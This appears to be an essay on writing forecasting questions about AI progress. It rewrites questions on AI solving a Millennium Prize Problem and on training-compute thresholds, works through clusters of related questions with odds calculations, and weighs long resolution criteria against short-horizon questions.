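Forecasting questions about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems differ mainly in how much human help they allow. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and its median answer was December 2035. Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets people design, train, fine-tune or prompt the model. The title of Metaculus user isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) doesn't restrict human help, and forecasters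 gave a 38% chance in November 2025. In *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" with a solution by 2040. The questions also have different deadlines, so their forecasts are not interchangeable.

The original here is modelled on the 2024 question:

> When will an AI, working independently, solve a Millennium Prize Problem and publish the proof in a peer-reviewed journal?

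The author wants to know whether AI can do mathematics of this standard without a mathematician's ideas. "Independently" could rule out any prompt at all, or only a hint about the proof. The journal condition makes the date depend on how fast reviewers work and on whether the journal accepts papers by AI. The rewrite is:

> Before 1 January 2030, will an AI system settle a Millennium Prize Problem without mathematical help from a person? A problem is eligible if no complete and correct solution was public before 1 January 2027. The system must prove or disprove the official statement, or prove that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot decide it, and the solution must be public before 1 January 2030. By 1 July 2030, a peer-reviewed journal must have accepted the solution, or a standard proof-checking program must have verified it. In the second case, two mathematicians with no ties to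 the developer must confirm that the program checked the right statement. Mathematical help means a proof strategy, an intermediate result or a correction that a person gives the system while it works on the problem. People may choose the problem, supply published papers and computing power, and restart the system. Ideas that reached the system earlier, through training or other users' conversations, do not count as help. The solution counts only if, by 1 July 2030, the developer publishes every human instruction from the work, or a statement signed by everyone who gave one.

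A companion question uses the same terms but allows any amount of human help, as long as the AI supplied at least one step the proof needs. The date in the second paragraph keeps earlier solutions from settling the question on its first day. The date is absolute, as Metaculus advises, because readers may not know when a question opened.

In the learning future, thousands of mathematicians talk to one system every day, and it settles a problem overnight after a one-line request. Readers of the original question could argue for years about whether the system worked independently, because some of its ideas may have come from those conversations. Under the rewrite, the answer is Yes once the proof passes its checks and the developer publishes the request. That answer could be wrong about the system's independence, because a user might have supplied the crucial idea the week before. The author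 accepts this risk because nobody could reliably trace an idea through so many conversations.

In the dull future, a mathematician devises a strategy and a commercial model fills in the details. A program verifies the proof in November 2029, and a journal accepts it in 2032. The original question stays open until 2032, and someone still has to decide whether the work meets the "independently" condition. Unless another solution qualifies, the rewritten question resolves No and its companion question resolves Yes by July 2030.

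### A training-compute threshold

> Will any company train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP before 2029?

FLOP here means arithmetic operations. The author wants to know how much computing the largest developers put into one system, which is a question about inputs and not about what the system can do. The draft leaves out which stages of training count and whose figure decides the answer. The second gap is the more serious one, given how few closed systems have public compute figures in Costa's audit. A resolver who waits for an announcement will probably answer No whatever the developers have done. The rewrite is:

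> Before 1 January 2029, will a developer have used at least 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a single AI system? The count covers initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including the system's attempts at practice problems. If the system began as a copy of an earlier one, the earlier one's training counts too. Abandoned experiments do not count, and customers' use counts only if the system learns from it. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. If copies of a system are later trained separately, each counts as a separate system, and its total includes the training it shares with the others. The question resolves Yes if, by 31 March 2029, a developer publishes a figure that meets these terms. Otherwise, three named analysts will each publish the probability that some developer reached the threshold, with reasons, and the question will resolve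 at the median of their probabilities.

In the learning future, the most heavily trained system has used 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Two million customers then receive their own copies, and each copy learns from its owner with another 10²¹ operations. Together, the copies have used 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations, well over the threshold, but no single copy has used much more than 7 × 10²⁶. Either total could decide the original question. Under the rule on copies, the answer is clearly No, so the analysts would put the probability close to zero.

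In the dull future, developers publish nothing. The analysts study chip purchases and electricity use, and give probabilities of 55%, 60% and 75%. The question resolves at 60%. If the platform scores forecasts by their squared distance from the answer, someone who said 80% gets 0.04 and someone who said 10% gets 0.25. The original question would have resolved No by default, without real evidence, and the second forecaster would have scored much better than the first.

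Metaculus can't resolve a yes-or-no question at a percentage. An author there could instead ask for the analysts' median estimate of the largest amount of training compute. It's worth asking separately whether any developer will publish its own figure, because forecasting what developers will disclose is different from forecasting how much compute they will use.

### Precision, relevance and sets of questions

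The rewrites are more precise than the originals, but even the first covers only how AI performs on sample accounts, not what real firms do. This is the trade-off between rigour and relevance again. Tetlock observes that questions with completely clear resolutions tend to be about small things. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, while a tournament question can be about Spanish bond yields, which by themselves reveal little about the eurozone's stability. Critics compare forecasting tournaments to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

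The trade-off is mild when the proxy and the target almost always agree. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of using credible media reports to settle a question about a presidential election, but few proxies in AI are that reliable.

Tetlock's remedy is a cluster of small questions that each reveal something different about the large one. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, forecasters could predict naval clashes, disputes over fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. Good Judgment uses the same method for businesses, examining a subject from political, economic, financial and security angles, according to Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected during Tetlock's class that each event might have its own cause, so together they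 would not necessarily show aggression. Tetlock agreed that the events prove nothing but said they shift the probabilities.

How far they shift depends on how much likelier each result is if the target is true. A set of questions about bookkeeping might include a narrow test, a real-world outcome and a panel's judgement. The probabilities here are one author's guesses:

| Question | Chance of Yes if firms can hand over their books | Chance of Yes if they can't | Ratio |
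|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI pass 60% of LedgerBench by the end of 2028? | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Will 10% of small firms in a yearly survey report that nobody on the staff or outside it keeps their books by hand? | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Will most of a named panel of accountants judge that firms can hand over their books? | 80% | 15% | 5.3 |

Suppose the author starts with a 30% belief in the target, or odds of 0.43 to 1. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A Yes on the test alone raises the belief to 40%, and a Yes on the survey alone raises it to 75%. Multiplying by all three ratios gives 96%, which is too high because the accountants will have read about the test and the survey, so the calculation counts some evidence twice. This is why *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* looks for indicators that are closely related to the outcome but not to each other.

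If the test resolves Yes and the survey resolves No, the test may be simpler than the real work, or firms may have legal reasons to keep people they no longer need. The accountants should know which.

A set like this is also harder to break. A new kind of AI may make the test obsolete, but the survey should still be usable because it is about who does the work, not what software they use. If each of three questions has a 50% chance of lasting to the deadline, the chance that at least one lasts is 88% if they fail independently, but only 50% if they all fail together. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tracking several imperfect signals instead of a single measure.

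The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, uses all three kinds of question, spread over many aspects of AI. Each month it surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its narrow tests include the FrontierMath benchmark, which 23% of experts expected AI to saturate by the end of 2030. One real-world outcome is the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. It was about 4% in November 2024, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later round on company valuations, hiring and data centres. The institute has also asked experts to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next round.

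LEAP's panel-judgement question is which scenario its members will choose in 2030. Tetlock described this kind of question in 2015 and credited the idea to Drazen Prelec of MIT. For example, forecasters would predict whether a panel of experts on Russia would consider the country more aggressive than the year before, so nobody would have to define "aggressive".

This is convenient, but a forecast of a vote depends both on what the member expects to happen and on how they expect the panel to judge it, as with a resolution council. A member who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote for that scenario if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should forecast a vote share of 35%. Asking for the member's own probability of rapid progress as well would separate the two. LEAP's members will also be voting on something they have forecast, which gives them a reason to judge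 that their predictions came true. And the institute plans its monthly surveys only through 2028, so it will have to reconvene the panel two years later for the vote.

Tetlock also suggests that people who disagree about the large question each write ten or twenty questions on which they expect to do better than the other side. A side wins if it does better on its opponents' questions as well as its own. This might have helped the AI Digest survey, whose benchmark questions didn't distinguish people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 from those who didn't.

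### Do long criteria do more harm than good?

The LedgerBench rewrite is more than ten times as long as the question it replaces, and few people enjoy reading such text. But interest in the subject probably affects how many people forecast more than the length of the criteria does. The question on weakly general AI drew about 1,800 forecasters despite its four detailed tests. Metaculus' 2024 question on the Millennium Prize Problems, with its two extra conditions, had attracted 17 forecasters, compared with 230 for isinlor's, but isinlor's had been open for more than five years.

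Human patience for long criteria also matters less than it did, because bots can read them easily. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistical significance. FutureSearch tells its customers to give bots the full text, "fine print included".

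Length burdens the resolver more. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff over 15 minutes to resolve, which would rule out a question that requires running LedgerBench unless someone else ran it. People will still see the title first, so it should match the criteria exactly. Metaculus also tells moderators to remove any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful. Authors can use the outsiders' test to find such details. If deleting a clause changes none of the outsiders' answers, the author can probably leave it out.

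The other complaint is that detailed rules create loopholes. A reader who sees a list of three exclusions may conclude that a fourth case is allowed. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways questions fail, meaning results that satisfy the text without the development the author had in mind. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts writing the details at the start with stating general principles and a procedure for deciding details later. As with wording and intent, details are fairer for foreseeable cases, while a principle is more useful after a category change. An author can use both by defining the foreseeable cases, labelling any list as examples, and leaving the rest to the target sentence and a named resolver.

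### Would short questions work better?

Replacing a three-year question with a new one every three months would avoid much of the risk. If four dependencies each have a 90% chance of surviving a year, a three-month question has a 90% chance of staying intact, compared with 28% over three years. The question writer can also update the wording each time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* offers some support for this approach. It predicts that the most useful forecasters of long-run risks will be people who keep updating short-range forecasts, rather than long-range visionaries.

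Questions that cover a short period can hide large disagreements. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 46% chance of happening within three years and another gives it 20%. If the risk is constant, those forecasts are about 5% and 2% per quarter. After 12 quarters in which the event didn't happen, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by only about 1.5 to 1. If the author had rewritten the question several times during those quarters, the two might not have been forecasting the same event.

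Every new draft can also introduce new mistakes. Bosse and colleagues' questions ran for about three months at most, yet some had faults from the start. Short questions give frequent feedback, so they work well beside a long question on the same target. At each review, reviewers can use them to check whether the long question's terms are becoming harder to apply.

A series of three-month questions can't replace a long-range question for anyone who has to decide years ahead. A college that admits accounting students in 2027 needs to know now what bookkeeping will look like when they graduate in 2030. The short questions wouldn't cover 2030 until the students had finished the course.
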